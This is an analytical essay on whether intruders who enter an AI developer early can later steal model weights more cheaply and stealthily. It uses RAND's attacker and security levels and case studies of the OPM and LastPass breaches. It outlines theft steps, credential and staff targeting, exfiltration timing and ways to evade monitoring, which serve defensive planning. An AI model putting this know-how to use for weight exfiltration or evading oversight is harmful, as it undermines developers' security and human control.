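# What Early Access Yields Attackers Before Valuable Model Weights Exist

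## What a weight thief needs, and what can be gathered before the weights exist

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's usage limits or monitoring.

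An intruder may enter a developer's network years before valuable weights exist, while the company is still training models that nobody would go to great lengths to steal. The intruder can already learn about the network, passwords, source code, staff, and the company's habits in building software and models. The claim is that an intruder who collects this information early can steal the weights later at lower cost, in less time and with less risk of discovery. The evidence has to come largely from other industries, because as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

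A foothold is an intruder's unauthorised access to some part of an organisation's systems. Early access is a foothold gained before the organisation has the asset the intruder will eventually want. The yield is whatever the intruder copies or learns through the foothold.

### The file and where it sits

Size is the best natural defence that weights have. Developers of closed models rarely publish their file sizes, but open models give a fair idea. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), or between four and five bits each. Copying that file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. A thief who limited the transfer to one megabit per second to avoid notice would need nearly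 five months.

Almost everything else worth stealing from an AI developer is tiny compared with the weights. A password is a line of text. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

The weights are mostly kept in data centres, close to the specialised chips that train and run models, but they have also turned up in less guarded places. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group on AI security, said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a large model: the training run, research on the trained model, internal use by the company, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another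 organisation runs on its own premises. Each has its own staff and software, and often its own copy of the weights.

Encrypting the stored file gives only limited protection, because the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. The industry and government experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked protecting weights, code and data during use fourth in importance among the areas they considered.

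The weights file depends on two automated systems, and both exist in some form long before any dangerous model does. The training pipeline is the code, data flows and computer clusters that produce a model and store its weights. The build pipeline turns source code into finished, signed software, which may include the software that runs on those clusters.

### The steps of a theft

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking weights, in nine categories that range from password guessing to military takeover. A real operation combines several of them. A theft over the network has six steps.

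The thief has to get into the developer's systems through a software flaw, a careless employee, a supplier, or an accomplice who applies for a job. The first machine the thief reaches is unlikely to be where the model will be stored, so the thief then has to learn which networks exist, how they connect, and which of them will hold the model.

The thief next needs an identity. Only some accounts can read the weights, so the thief needs one of those or control of a program that acts for one. A user proves the right to an account with a credential, which is a password, key or token. With that identity, the thief has to reach the storage, which usually requires lateral movement from the first compromised machine or account to others.

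The thief then has to move the file out, a step called exfiltration, which is harder when the file is large. The thief must also stay undetected throughout, because a defender who notices them exploring can shut them out before they reach anything. The time between an intruder's entry and discovery is called dwell time.

A thief who has stolen the weights still has to run the model. RAND says this requires computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and considers neither much of an obstacle. It estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A thief who already has the developer's source code would not need to infer it.

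*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the firm Gladstone AI, reports a former OpenAI researcher's account of two security flaws. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other, by his assessment, would have let any employee take weights off the servers undetected. He said the company left both unrepaired for months, and he did not know whether it had fixed them since. This is one unnamed person's word. According to the account, the company had described the second flaw in its internal documentation and chat channels. If that is right, an intruder who could only read staff messages would have learned a way to steal the weights.

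### What an intruder can collect in advance

Six kinds of yield come up again and again in accounts of early intrusions. Each serves some steps of the theft better than others.

| Yield | What the intruder gains | Step it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Network maps | Which systems exist, how they connect, where the barriers stand | Learning the layout |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that may still work | Obtaining an identity that can read the weights |
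| Source code | Flaws in the software around the storage, and secrets that programmers left in it | Reaching the storage |
| Organisational charts | Who will have authority over the training clusters | Obtaining an identity, by choosing whose to steal |
| Employee identities | Names, contact details, roles, personal pressure points | Getting in, or getting back in |
| Pipeline knowledge | How staff write, copy and move weights in ordinary work | Moving the file out and staying unseen |

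The table slightly overstates the early intruder's advantage. Before the model exists, the developer may not have created the accounts that will read it or built the cluster that will store it. An organisational chart from that period identifies the people who will probably receive such accounts, which is less useful than having access to one. Knowledge also doesn't make the weights file any smaller. RAND's stricter levels of defence include hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave, and the cap applies however much the intruder has learned.

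Gathering what early access yields, however, seems to be within reach of quite weak attackers. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), experts rated 44 attack vectors for attackers of every strength. They judged several feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering of staff, and former employees. These rely on the defender's ordinary human mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

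The experts were rating the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models, rather than the theft of any one model's weights. Their ratings are more relevant to weight theft than they may seem, because these insights are scattered through code, documents, chat and people's heads, where an intruder also finds network diagrams, stray passwords and the names of whoever runs the clusters. Since the insights are already worth stealing, a spy may have good reason to be inside an AI developer years before its weights become the target, and can gather material for a later theft with little extra effort.

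The value of early access depends largely on whether the intruder stays. Documents copied in a single theft go out of date as staff resign and engineers rebuild networks, and a stolen password file can become worthless in an afternoon if the company rotates its credentials (replaces them so that the stolen ones stop working). An intruder who keeps working access can update the stolen information as the company changes, but each additional month inside is another month in which someone may notice.

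### RAND's scale, and an attacker who does not fit it

Any claim that early access makes a theft cheaper requires some idea of what thefts cost. RAND ranks attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC), with a cost ceiling for a single operation at each level.

| Level | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
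| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | None |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | None for outside groups; significant for insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Not specified for the victim; vast infrastructure and state resources |
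| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND pairs this with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker of the same number. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL5 system should withstand the few operations that the most capable states prioritize above all others. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind.

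Early access ought to appear in the right-hand column of the table, but it mostly doesn't. RAND defines OC1, OC2 and the outside groups in OC3 as having no prior access to the organisation. Only OC5 has access built up over decades, and that phrase covers a state's reach in general, not necessarily a foothold in the particular victim. A ten-person criminal gang that broke into an AI developer two years ago and still holds a working login fits none of the categories. Its people and money match OC3, but RAND's OC3 outsiders start with no access, and its OC3 insiders have plenty of access but far fewer resources. The gang also lacks the state backing of OC4.

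RAND's report acknowledges that its scale combines several factors into one ranking. It lists pre-existing access among the factors it simplified, and it advises readers to adjust where an attacker differs from the template. Its advice for SL3 handles access better than the scale does, because it says defenders at that level must assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities". The gap is therefore more in the scale than in the recommended defences, but it still matters to anyone who uses the scale to choose a level. A developer that settles on SL3 because it fears criminals and not states has assumed, perhaps without meaning to, that the criminals start with no access.

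SL2 is less suited to stopping an intruder with a stolen employee login. RAND excludes insiders from the threat that SL2 addresses, and it observes that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pass for them. If Thiergart's guess was right, many developers in 2025 had only begun to build the defences that would catch such an intruder.

A foothold can also be overrated. RAND counts an attack vector as successful only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a random company machine with no useful permissions does not count. By that standard, early access has no value until the intruder turns it into something that helps with the later theft.

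### Who argues for protecting developers early

The best-known case for early protection came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024). He thought the theft of weights "doesn't matter that much right now" but would matter enormously once developers reached artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He gave two reasons to start early. Defences strong enough to keep a state away from the weights take years to build, because they need new hardware, new cluster designs and several rounds of testing. The algorithmic secrets behind those future models also needed protection years before the weights did, because they already existed or soon would.

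After a year of work and more than a hundred interviews, Harris and Harris also argue that security "can't be bolted on later", because essential infrastructure takes years to deliver and chips can't be redesigned overnight. They consider all the leading American developers "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and they report insiders' allegation that states have been stealing weights regularly. They also warn that components made in China could carry hidden means of surveillance or sabotage into the data centres that will one day hold the most sensitive models. A tampered component would give an attacker a foothold before there was anything to steal. Their evidence for penetration is mostly the judgement of unnamed former officials and lab staff, and they disclose no intrusion that would let a reader check it.

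*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published by the SL5 Task Force in March 2026, concentrates on the measures with the longest lead times, such as buildings, hardware procurement and organisational training, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues say developers cannot retrofit at short notice. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. The assets it lists for protection include the weights as well as research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models.

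All three want early protection, mainly because defenses take a long time to build. That reason can hold even if early intruders gain nothing useful. The claim about early access adds a separate reason not to delay, which is that an intruder may already be gathering information useful for stealing the weights while the developer is still getting round to its defenses. Thiergart came closest to this claim in her 2025 talk, where she said that the theft of algorithmic secrets can expose a company to better-informed sabotage. The claim about early access is roughly the same, with weight theft in place of sabotage, though she did not say how much better informed the attacker would be.

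### Why the later theft might cost less, go faster and make less noise

RAND's report best supports the argument about cost. Analysts often price an attack by adding up everything it requires, such as the estimated $500,000, in RAND's example, to buy or develop a way to run one's own code through Google's Chrome browser. RAND calls this method misleading for states and other persistent groups with their own infrastructure. These groups have already paid for their tools and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than the total.

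The same logic would apply to knowledge of the victim gained through early access. The intruder does the reconnaissance once, possibly with a small team and no time pressure, and a password that still works may spare the intruder from needing an expensive software flaw. The logic is weaker here, though, because a state can reuse its tools against many victims, while a map of one company's network is useful only against that company and becomes less useful each month.

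Early access saves a thief time because some steps can be done in advance. A thief who starts from outside on the day a dangerous model finishes training has six steps to complete, while one who has been inside for two years may have about three left. For the defender, the period that matters runs from when the weights exist until strong defences surround them. A thief starting from outside who needs a year may miss that period, but a thief already inside who needs only a month probably won't. This advantage depends on the developer moving slowly or leaving old systems in place. If the developer puts the new model on fresh machines with new accounts, the thief has to redo some of the steps.

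Information gathered early can also help a thief avoid detection. Intruders give themselves away largely while exploring, when they try to reach systems that an employee would never try and set off alarms designed to catch this. RAND's SL3 includes honeypots, which are decoy systems that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. An intruder who already knows the network can avoid them, and one using a real employee's credential looks like that employee. Knowledge of the training pipeline might also let a thief hide the outgoing file among the company's usual large transfers.

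Early access may also help an intruder avoid detection. RAND expects an SL3 developer to check its machines frequently against a recorded baseline configuration. If the intruder altered those machines before the developer recorded the baseline, the baseline may include the alteration.

RAND states that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, which would leave time for all of this. However, the study it cites is about the related question of how long software flaws stay secret, so evidence on how long intruders go unnoticed has to come from individual cases. Early access still carries a risk of discovery. It moves the activity most likely to be noticed to a time when the developer may have fewer people watching, but an intruder caught then can lose the chance to steal the weights later if the developer responds by changing everything.

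### What would count as evidence

All of this is plausible, but plausible stories about espionage are easy to make up. A documented case supports the claim only if the intruders broke in early and did not get, or could not yet get, what they finally stole; they took or learned something identifiable in that early intrusion; and there is proof that they used it in the later theft.

Proof that an early theft helped with a later one is usually missing. Companies and governments often announce that stolen material "could" help an attacker, but that prediction doesn't show that anyone used it. A post-mortem that traces a login in the second theft to a credential copied in the first would be proof. So would a later break-in that depended on a fact the intruders could have learned only from the material stolen earlier. If one group broke in twice and the first break-in looks, in hindsight, like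 preparation, that is some evidence, but the same group with the same skills might have succeeded the second time anyway.

Passing the test shows that the thieves used what they gathered early, but not how much it saved them, because nobody can observe the same theft without it. The closest substitute is a case in which the intruders tried to go further and failed until they had the stolen item.

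The public record is also skewed in both directions. When a major theft comes to light, investigators work backwards and find the minor one that preceded it. Nobody does this for a minor theft that led nowhere, so the published cases make early access look more reliably useful than it is. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and patient early work seems most likely to have helped in those attacks.

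## The US Office of Personnel Management, 2013–2015: network manuals taken before personnel files

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency. At the time of the thefts, it also ran background investigations for security clearances and kept the files, which could record an applicant's drug use, gambling debts or mental health consultations, according to the computer crime news site Krebs on Security (2016). Intruders stole these files in 2014, after an intruder had copied documents about the computer systems that held them. This sequence makes OPM an obvious case for the claim about early access, but the evidence that the first theft helped the second is weaker than the sequence suggests.

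The fullest public account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee. The committee's Democratic minority dissented from the report. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, declined to name the country responsible, but outside experts widely blame hackers working with the Chinese government.

### Two intruders at once

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known access to OPM's network to July 2012. Investigators know of it only through malware they found in 2015. The next trace, from November 2013, is the earliest activity that the committee connects with the theft of technical documents. OPM kept few logs in those years. In Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), a committee staffer says the country will probably never know what the intruders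 touched during a period of about 17 months.

On March 20, 2014, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had spotted data leaving OPM's network. The Register (2016) described the data as mainly network specifications and IT administrators' files. OPM and US-CERT chose to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, for a while to learn what X1 wanted. X1 was working towards the background-investigation system and, according to the committee's timeline, copied documents about it while officials were watching.

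OPM stopped watching X1 when it saw the intruder load keystroke loggers onto the workstations of several database administrators. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," OPM's head of IT security operations, Jeff Wagner, said in an account carried by CBS News, and he now worried about leaving them in too long. On May 27, OPM carried out an expulsion it called the Big Bang. US-CERT's director, Ann Barron-DiCamillo, later testified that the response team concluded on May 28 that the intruder was gone.

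The team was apparently right about X1. But on May 7 a second intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in with OPM credentials assigned to an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations. X2 installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way back in, and the Big Bang left both in place. In June X2 opened a remote session that contacted servers supporting background investigations. By June 23, according to the security news site Dark Reading (2016), the attackers had reached the mainframe, the large central computer that stored the files.

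X2 copied the background-investigation files in July and August 2014. They covered 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or others in their households. In December the intruder moved to a Department of the Interior data centre that housed other OPM records and took 4.2 million personnel records. In the last theft, around March 26, 2015, the intruder took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The personnel records and the background files overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

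OPM found X2 on April 15, 2015. According to a 2016 letter for the House Oversight Committee by its senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, security staff noticed an unfamiliar encryption certificate on the network, and a contract engineer, Brendan Saulsbury, traced it to malware that was contacting an outside server. The malicious file was disguised as part of McAfee antivirus, which OPM didn't use, so Saulsbury was certain he had found an intruder. X2's dwell time was just over eleven months counting from the KeyPoint login, or about sixteen counting from December 2013, the date of the earliest activity the committee associates with the theft of the files.

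### What a system manual tells a thief

OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, testified in June 2015 that X1 had taken "outdated security documents", manuals about the servers, and manuals about how OPM did business (House Oversight Committee, *OPM Data Breach*, hearing transcript, 2015). She agreed that a reader could learn the platform and infrastructure of OPM's systems from these documents. The committee's majority staff also found that X1 had taken the names of certain contractors and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, but could not establish the full extent of the theft.

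Such manuals save an attacker a lot of searching. OPM's inspector general counted 47 major systems at the agency in 2014, and most would have been of little interest to an attacker looking for clearance files. A manual for the right system identifies the application, the servers it runs on and the other systems that exchange data with it. It may also identify the servers' administrators, so the attacker knows whose passwords to steal. A manual about business procedures can reveal which outside companies log in and why, and a contractor's login may be easier to obtain than an administrator's.

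A witness who worked on the response to both breaches also told the committee that the documents would help an attacker who wanted the background files, because "it gives them more familiarity with how the systems are architected". The witness added that some of the documents might contain account names, machine names or network addresses for the critical systems. The Register cited the head of the National Security Agency's hacking unit, who regarded collecting this kind of material as the first stage of any serious attack.

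Seymour's word "outdated" suggests the manuals were worth less than this, but I would not put much weight on it because parts of OPM's technology were very old. Chaffetz complained at the hearing that the agency still depended on COBOL, a programming language that newspapers were writing about in 1963. Systems like that change slowly, so an old description can stay accurate for years.

The inspector general's annual audits had identified serious weaknesses in OPM's security as far back as 2007, according to a lawsuit brought by the federal employees' union AFGE (2015). Chaffetz told the hearing that the inspector general had found OPM's inventory of its servers, databases and network devices incomplete. Seymour replied that the finding dated from 2014 and that the inventory had since been completed. If the inventory was incomplete at the time of the thefts, the intruder's information about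 the network may not have been much worse than OPM's own.

OPM responded to the first theft by starting to build a new network, to which it planned to move all its systems. But the inspector general, Patrick McFarland, testified in June 2015 that the agency had not yet identified all the applications it would have to move. So when X2 took the background files, they were probably still on the systems that the manuals described.

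### What officials said about the loss

Press reports revealed the first breach in July 2014. OPM (2014) responded with a notice that neither it nor US-CERT had identified any loss of personally identifiable information, and that employees did not need to do anything. Ten days later the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, told a television interviewer that there had been no breach in security and that no information had been lost. X2 was inside the network at the time and copied the background files that summer.

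When questioned in 2015 about the interview, Archuleta said she had understood the question to be about personal information. Chaffetz called her answer a lie and predicted that the loss of the manuals would turn out to be "the step that allowed them to come back". Archuleta's explanation is at least believable, because organisations usually measure a breach by the personal data stolen, and X1 had taken almost none. An AI developer that lost its network diagrams could truthfully make a similar statement.

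Seymour was still fairly relaxed about the documents on April 22, 2015, when she told the committee that OPM's antiquated technology might have worked in its favour. Attackers had taken the background files about eight months earlier. OPM's staff had discovered X2 a week before her testimony, but the agency did not determine until May 20 that the theft of background data was a major incident.

The committee's majority reached a much harsher verdict. It had to press OPM for the stolen documents, which the agency first supplied heavily redacted and handed over in full only in February 2016, after a subpoena. The majority staff concluded that the material provided "a roadmap to the OPM IT environment and key users". They had read the documents, so their judgement of how useful these would be to an attacker deserves some weight, but it is much weaker evidence on whether X2 ever used them.

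### Did the manuals guide the second theft?

The three-part test requires an early break-in that fell short of the attackers' final target, identifiable stolen material, and proof that the same attackers later used it. The material X1 stole is identifiable, and X1 left without the background files. But because the test applies to a single group of attackers, the case passes even the first part only if X1 and X2 were working together. If they were unconnected, the manuals X1 took didn't help X2.

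The majority concluded that the breaches were "likely connected and possibly coordinated", according to the House Oversight Committee's summary. It attributed the first to a group that security companies call Axiom and the second to one they call Deep Panda. Both reportedly have ties to the Chinese state. Federal News Network reports that these attributions rest on the malware present and on methods resembling those used in earlier hacks publicly linked to the same groups. Dark Reading reports that the two groups used similar malware, infrastructure and methods against OPM.

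Similar tools are only moderate evidence of coordination, since two teams could get their tools from the same supplier without sharing what they steal. The choice of target seems to me stronger evidence. X1 was getting close to the background-investigation system in May 2014, and X2, who entered that month, was copying files from it by July. But any foreign intelligence service would have wanted those files, and OPM maintained that the two attackers were unrelated. A connection is more likely than not, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one group passed documents to the other.

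There is even less evidence that X2 used the manuals. The committee's published findings do not trace any login or movement by X2 to a particular stolen document, and OPM's missing logs may make that impossible. Chaffetz said that both intruders had established themselves in the network by the beginning of 2014, but the committee's timeline puts the copying of the documents in the spring of that year. On those dates, X2 did not need the documents to get in. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the removal of manuals to November 2013, which would make it more plausible that they helped.

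X2 needed a working login to enter the network in May. The manuals could have helped most after that, as X2 moved from the login to the mainframe, which took at most 47 days. The committee describes X2 as moving throughout the network and obtaining more powerful credentials. An intruder who didn't know the network's layout would behave this way, but one who did would still have needed the credentials. OPM's defences were also weak enough that X2 may not have needed much help, since 99 percent of users could log in with only a password.

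Nothing published shows that the documents taken in the first theft named the contractor's employee whose identity X2 used in the second, although they did include contractors' names. The committee acknowledged that it could not fully explain how and when the attackers got in. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, testified that there was no evidence that his company was responsible, and that the employee had been working on OPM's systems, not KeyPoint's. Someone installed malware on a KeyPoint web server, but not until June 5, four weeks after X2's login.

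The committee's Democrats emphasized different points. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) describes a "well-planned campaign" by a sophisticated adversary against both OPM and its contractors. It stresses that the attackers used a contractor's credentials to disguise their first movements, and blames weak security requirements for contractors. It also credits Seymour with deploying the tools that eventually caught the intruder, and says that nobody else, including the intelligence agencies, had noticed anything.

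If this was a single campaign, the attackers are more likely to have shared what they stole. But if the contractor's login was as important as the Democrats suggested, the theft of the manuals explains less of the breach. The Democrats and the majority apparently also disagreed about who the hackers were. According to CIAB's *House Report on OPM Breach Reveals Two Findings*, the Democrats' memo blamed the same hackers for the breach at the health insurer Anthem, while Dark Reading reports that the majority attributed the Anthem breach to another group.

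Both sides had political reasons for their emphasis. Chaffetz had called for Seymour's resignation at least five times, and it helped his case if her agency had dismissed the theft of the manuals and then lost the personnel files. Cummings was defending her, so he had reason to focus on the contractors. Neither side published evidence that X2 had used the manuals.

### The intruder that the expulsion missed

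OPM had a sensible reason to watch X1 before acting, since an intruder expelled too soon may return by a route the defenders never found. But OPM watched for more than two months, during which X1 copied documents and X2 got in with a valid login. OPM's staff believed they had X1 contained, and with their attention on X1 they had little reason to suspect someone who appeared to be a KeyPoint employee.

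Chaffetz argued that OPM should have secured its data in March 2014 and then "pulled the plug". That might have saved the files, but it would have disrupted OPM's work. When the inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down eleven systems that lacked valid security authorisation, Archuleta objected that retirees would go unpaid and that the agency could not issue new clearances. Expelling X1 in March would also not have been enough if X2 was already inside, as Chaffetz believed. OPM would have needed to search for every other intruder and replace any credentials they might hold, a far larger job than removing one known attacker.

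In early 2015 OPM began requiring a second proof of identity, in addition to a password, for remote logins. Barron-DiCamillo testified that this had ended X2's access by the time her team investigated. The majority staff thought OPM could have significantly delayed or mitigated the theft if it had fully imposed the requirement when it first learned that hackers were after the background files. The stolen KeyPoint password would then have been useless on its own, whatever X2 had learned from the manuals.

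## LastPass, 2022: source code and staff knowledge used to reach the customer vaults

There is much better evidence for LastPass than for OPM that stolen information was used in a later theft. Nobody has shown that the intruders who took OPM's personnel files used the stolen manuals. LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps a customer's passwords and private notes in an encrypted file called a vault. In August 2022 an intruder stole LastPass source code that contained an encrypted key. Over the following weeks, someone used that key to copy backups of the customers' vaults.

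The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains why it fined LastPass. The notice relies heavily on letters from LastPass's lawyers, so it is largely the company's own account. LastPass had little reason to invent a link between the two thefts, since it had already declared the first one closed. LastPass's descriptions of the intruder's sophistication deserve more caution, because the ICO counted that sophistication in the company's favour.

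### Three keys, kept in two places

LastPass ran its service from its own data centres and kept backups in Amazon's cloud storage. Reading the backups required three secrets: an access key to open the storage account, a storage key to decrypt the backups, and an unlocking key to decrypt the storage key, which LastPass kept in encrypted form. Customers' vaults were also encrypted inside the backups, each under a master password that LastPass never held.

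The encrypted storage key was in a source code repository. The key to decrypt it was in the work vaults of four senior engineers, because LastPass employees used their own product. An attacker who stole only the code therefore couldn't read the backups. However, at least one engineer's vault also contained the access key, so an attacker had to steal from only two places, the repository and that vault.

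### The code theft

On August 11, 2022, an Amazon monitoring service raised an alert because a LastPass employee's account had tried to run commands for managing access rights without permission. LastPass traced the activity to a software developer's company laptop. The intruder had waited for the developer to log in with multi-factor authentication, then used that login while disguising the connection's origin with a commercial service.

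The intruder took 14 of about 200 repositories, along with internal scripts and documents on how the development environment worked. The code included some company credentials in plain text and others encrypted, among them the storage key. The intruder took no customer data because LastPass kept none in that environment. The company never learned how the intruder got into the laptop or everything they did there, partly because the intruder had covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled software upgrade happened at the same time.

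LastPass responded more thoroughly than OPM. The company hired the security firm Mandiant, destroyed the development environment and rebuilt it over six weeks. It replaced the plain-text credentials that the intruder might have seen. Between August 16 and 18 it rotated the access keys, which had not been in the stolen code. But LastPass believed the storage key was still safe, because it was encrypted and the key to decrypt it was stored elsewhere.

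In *Notice of Security Incident*, LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba (2022), told customers on August 25 that they did not need to do anything. On September 15 he announced that the investigation was complete and that the intruder had been active for four days in August, with "no evidence of any threat actor activity beyond the established timeline". But an intruder was copying the vault backups that September. OPM had similarly reassured its employees in July 2014, also while the larger theft was under way.

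### From the laptop to an engineer's home

On August 12, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation, an intruder broke into the home computer of a senior DevOps engineer. The engineer helped run the systems on which LastPass built and operated its software, and was one of the four people who held the unlocking key. The intruder exploited a known and serious flaw in the engineer's version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music at home, to install a keylogger. The keylogger recorded what the engineer typed, including the master password. The intruder got past the second identity check with a cookie, stolen from the engineer, that marked a device as trusted.

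LastPass allowed staff to open their work vaults from personal computers. It also encouraged them to link their personal and work vaults under one master password, so the password the intruder captured opened both. The work vault contained the unlocking key and the access key, which, together with the storage key from the stolen code, gave the intruder everything needed to read the backups.

Rotating the access keys did not stop the intruder, who returned to the engineer's vault on August 19, 20 and 22 and exported its contents on August 20. The ICO dates the copying of backups from August 19, after the rotation, so the intruder must have had working keys by then, most likely replacements from the vault. Continued access to the vault was more useful than a one-off copy of it, because the intruder could still open it and find the new keys after LastPass made the old ones useless.

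LastPass eventually rotated the storage key too, as part of rebuilding its systems, although it had believed the key was safe. The rebuild took six weeks from mid-August, and the copying stopped on September 22. The new storage key may have ended the theft, but nobody has confirmed this, and the intruder may have stopped by choice. OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by Alberta's privacy regulator, cites LastPass as saying that the copying started later, on September 8, and that the latest backup taken was dated September 16, five weeks after the company had caught an intruder in its code.

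The thefts fit together as follows:

| Item | Where the intruder got it | Use in the vault theft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical information | Development environment | Choosing which employee to attack, according to LastPass |
| Encrypted storage key | Stolen source code | Decrypting the backups, once unlocked |
| Plain-text credentials | Stolen source code | None known; LastPass replaced them |
| Data from another organisation's breach | Outside LastPass | Helping with the attack on the engineer; details unpublished |
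| Master password | Engineer's home computer | Opening the work vault |
| Unlocking key and access key | Engineer's work vault | Making the storage key usable and entering the storage account |

The case passes the three-part test because of the storage key. The intruder took the key from a place that held no vaults, and whoever later copied the backups needed it to decrypt them. The ICO says it cannot confirm that the same person or group carried out both thefts. That doubt seriously weakens the OPM case but matters much less here, because even two separate groups would have had to share the key.

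The evidence is weaker on how the intruder chose the engineer. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023) says the intruder used information from the code theft "to identify targets". LastPass has not published which file identified the engineer, or whether any file listed all four engineers. The code for the backup system may have been enough, since a repository usually records who made each change. But NetSec.News' *LastPass Says DevOps Engineer's Home Computer was Hacked* reports that the intruder also used data stolen in a different breach, so some of what they knew about the engineer may have come from outside LastPass.

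An intruder who had started with the engineer's home computer, without first stealing the code, would have found only two of the three keys. Getting the third, the storage key, would probably have taken another break-in, because LastPass says that staff could reach its internal network remotely only from a company laptop. The code theft also seems to have sped up the attack. The intruder compromised the home computer within about a day of the alert, so they had probably chosen the target before LastPass knew about the intrusion.

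### Why four names can be worth more than a software flaw

The Plex flaw affected any home computer running that version, and nearly all of those computers belonged to people with no connection to LastPass. It became useful against the company only once the intruder knew that one of them belonged to an engineer with the right keys.

According to TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*, the intruder had another possible source for the decryption keys but chose the shared folders in the engineers' vault. Attacking the storage system itself would have required finding a flaw in something that Amazon and LastPass both worked to protect. Attacking four people offers many more openings, because each has a home network, a phone and software that the employer has never checked. The intruder has to succeed with only one of them, and may be able to do so through an old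 flaw in a media player.

Employees' names also stay useful to an attacker longer than software flaws do. A software maker can fix a flaw for everyone with one update, and LastPass rotated its access keys in three days. It could not replace four senior engineers that quickly, or make an intruder forget who they were. The names lose their value when people leave or change jobs, or when the company changes the system so that no single employee has enough access to open it.

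LastPass sensibly limited the keys to four people, which left fewer accounts to steal. But this also made each of those accounts far more valuable, and LastPass did not protect them accordingly. *LastPass breach update* (2023), an independent critique, blamed a lax security policy that let an employee reach critical company data from a home computer. LastPass has since given all its employees managed laptops and phones and banned work on personal devices.

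The ICO thought that restricting the engineers' work vaults to company devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, since the laptop compromised in the code theft was a company one. A company laptop is still easier to monitor than a home computer and less likely to run personal software such as a media server.

The same reasoning applies to model weights. A careful AI developer lets few people read the complete weights, so those people's names are useful to an attacker even before the model exists.

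Staff identities have other uses, including impersonation, and a thief can also search stolen source code for flaws. Nothing published suggests that the LastPass intruder needed to use the material from the code theft in either way.

### Hiding behind an employee's login

The intruder first entered the engineer's vault on August 12, and Amazon's monitoring service raised no alert about the backup storage until October 15. According to the ICO, the alert was delayed because the intruder used the engineer's credentials and imitated the engineer's normal activity.

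Monitoring of this kind looks for behaviour that is unusual for an account or beyond its permissions. The backup keys were meant for reading backups, so a request with the correct keys for a file gave little cause for an alert. A different location, strange working hours or an unusually large download can still give an intruder away, but each also has innocent explanations, especially for engineers who work from home and fix problems at night.

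Both alerts that exposed the intruder came when the intruder tried something an account's real owner would not have done. In August, the intruder tried commands that the developer's account was not allowed to run. In October, the intruder attempted operations outside the normal scope of the account in use. An intruder who knew more about these employees' daily work might have avoided both mistakes.

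While LastPass's investigators were examining the development environment and the developer's laptop, the attacker was stealing the vaults through a different employee's home computer. NetSec.News reports that the second intrusion used different methods from the first, which made the connection harder to see.

Even the October alert did not bring a quick response. LastPass was still separating from its sister company, GoTo, and the security team sent its query to an email list made up of GoTo employees and one LastPass engineer. Nobody was sure whose job it was to investigate. LastPass's security operations team did not learn of the alerts until November 2, 82 days after the break-in at the engineer's home and a week after the intruder's last known activity.

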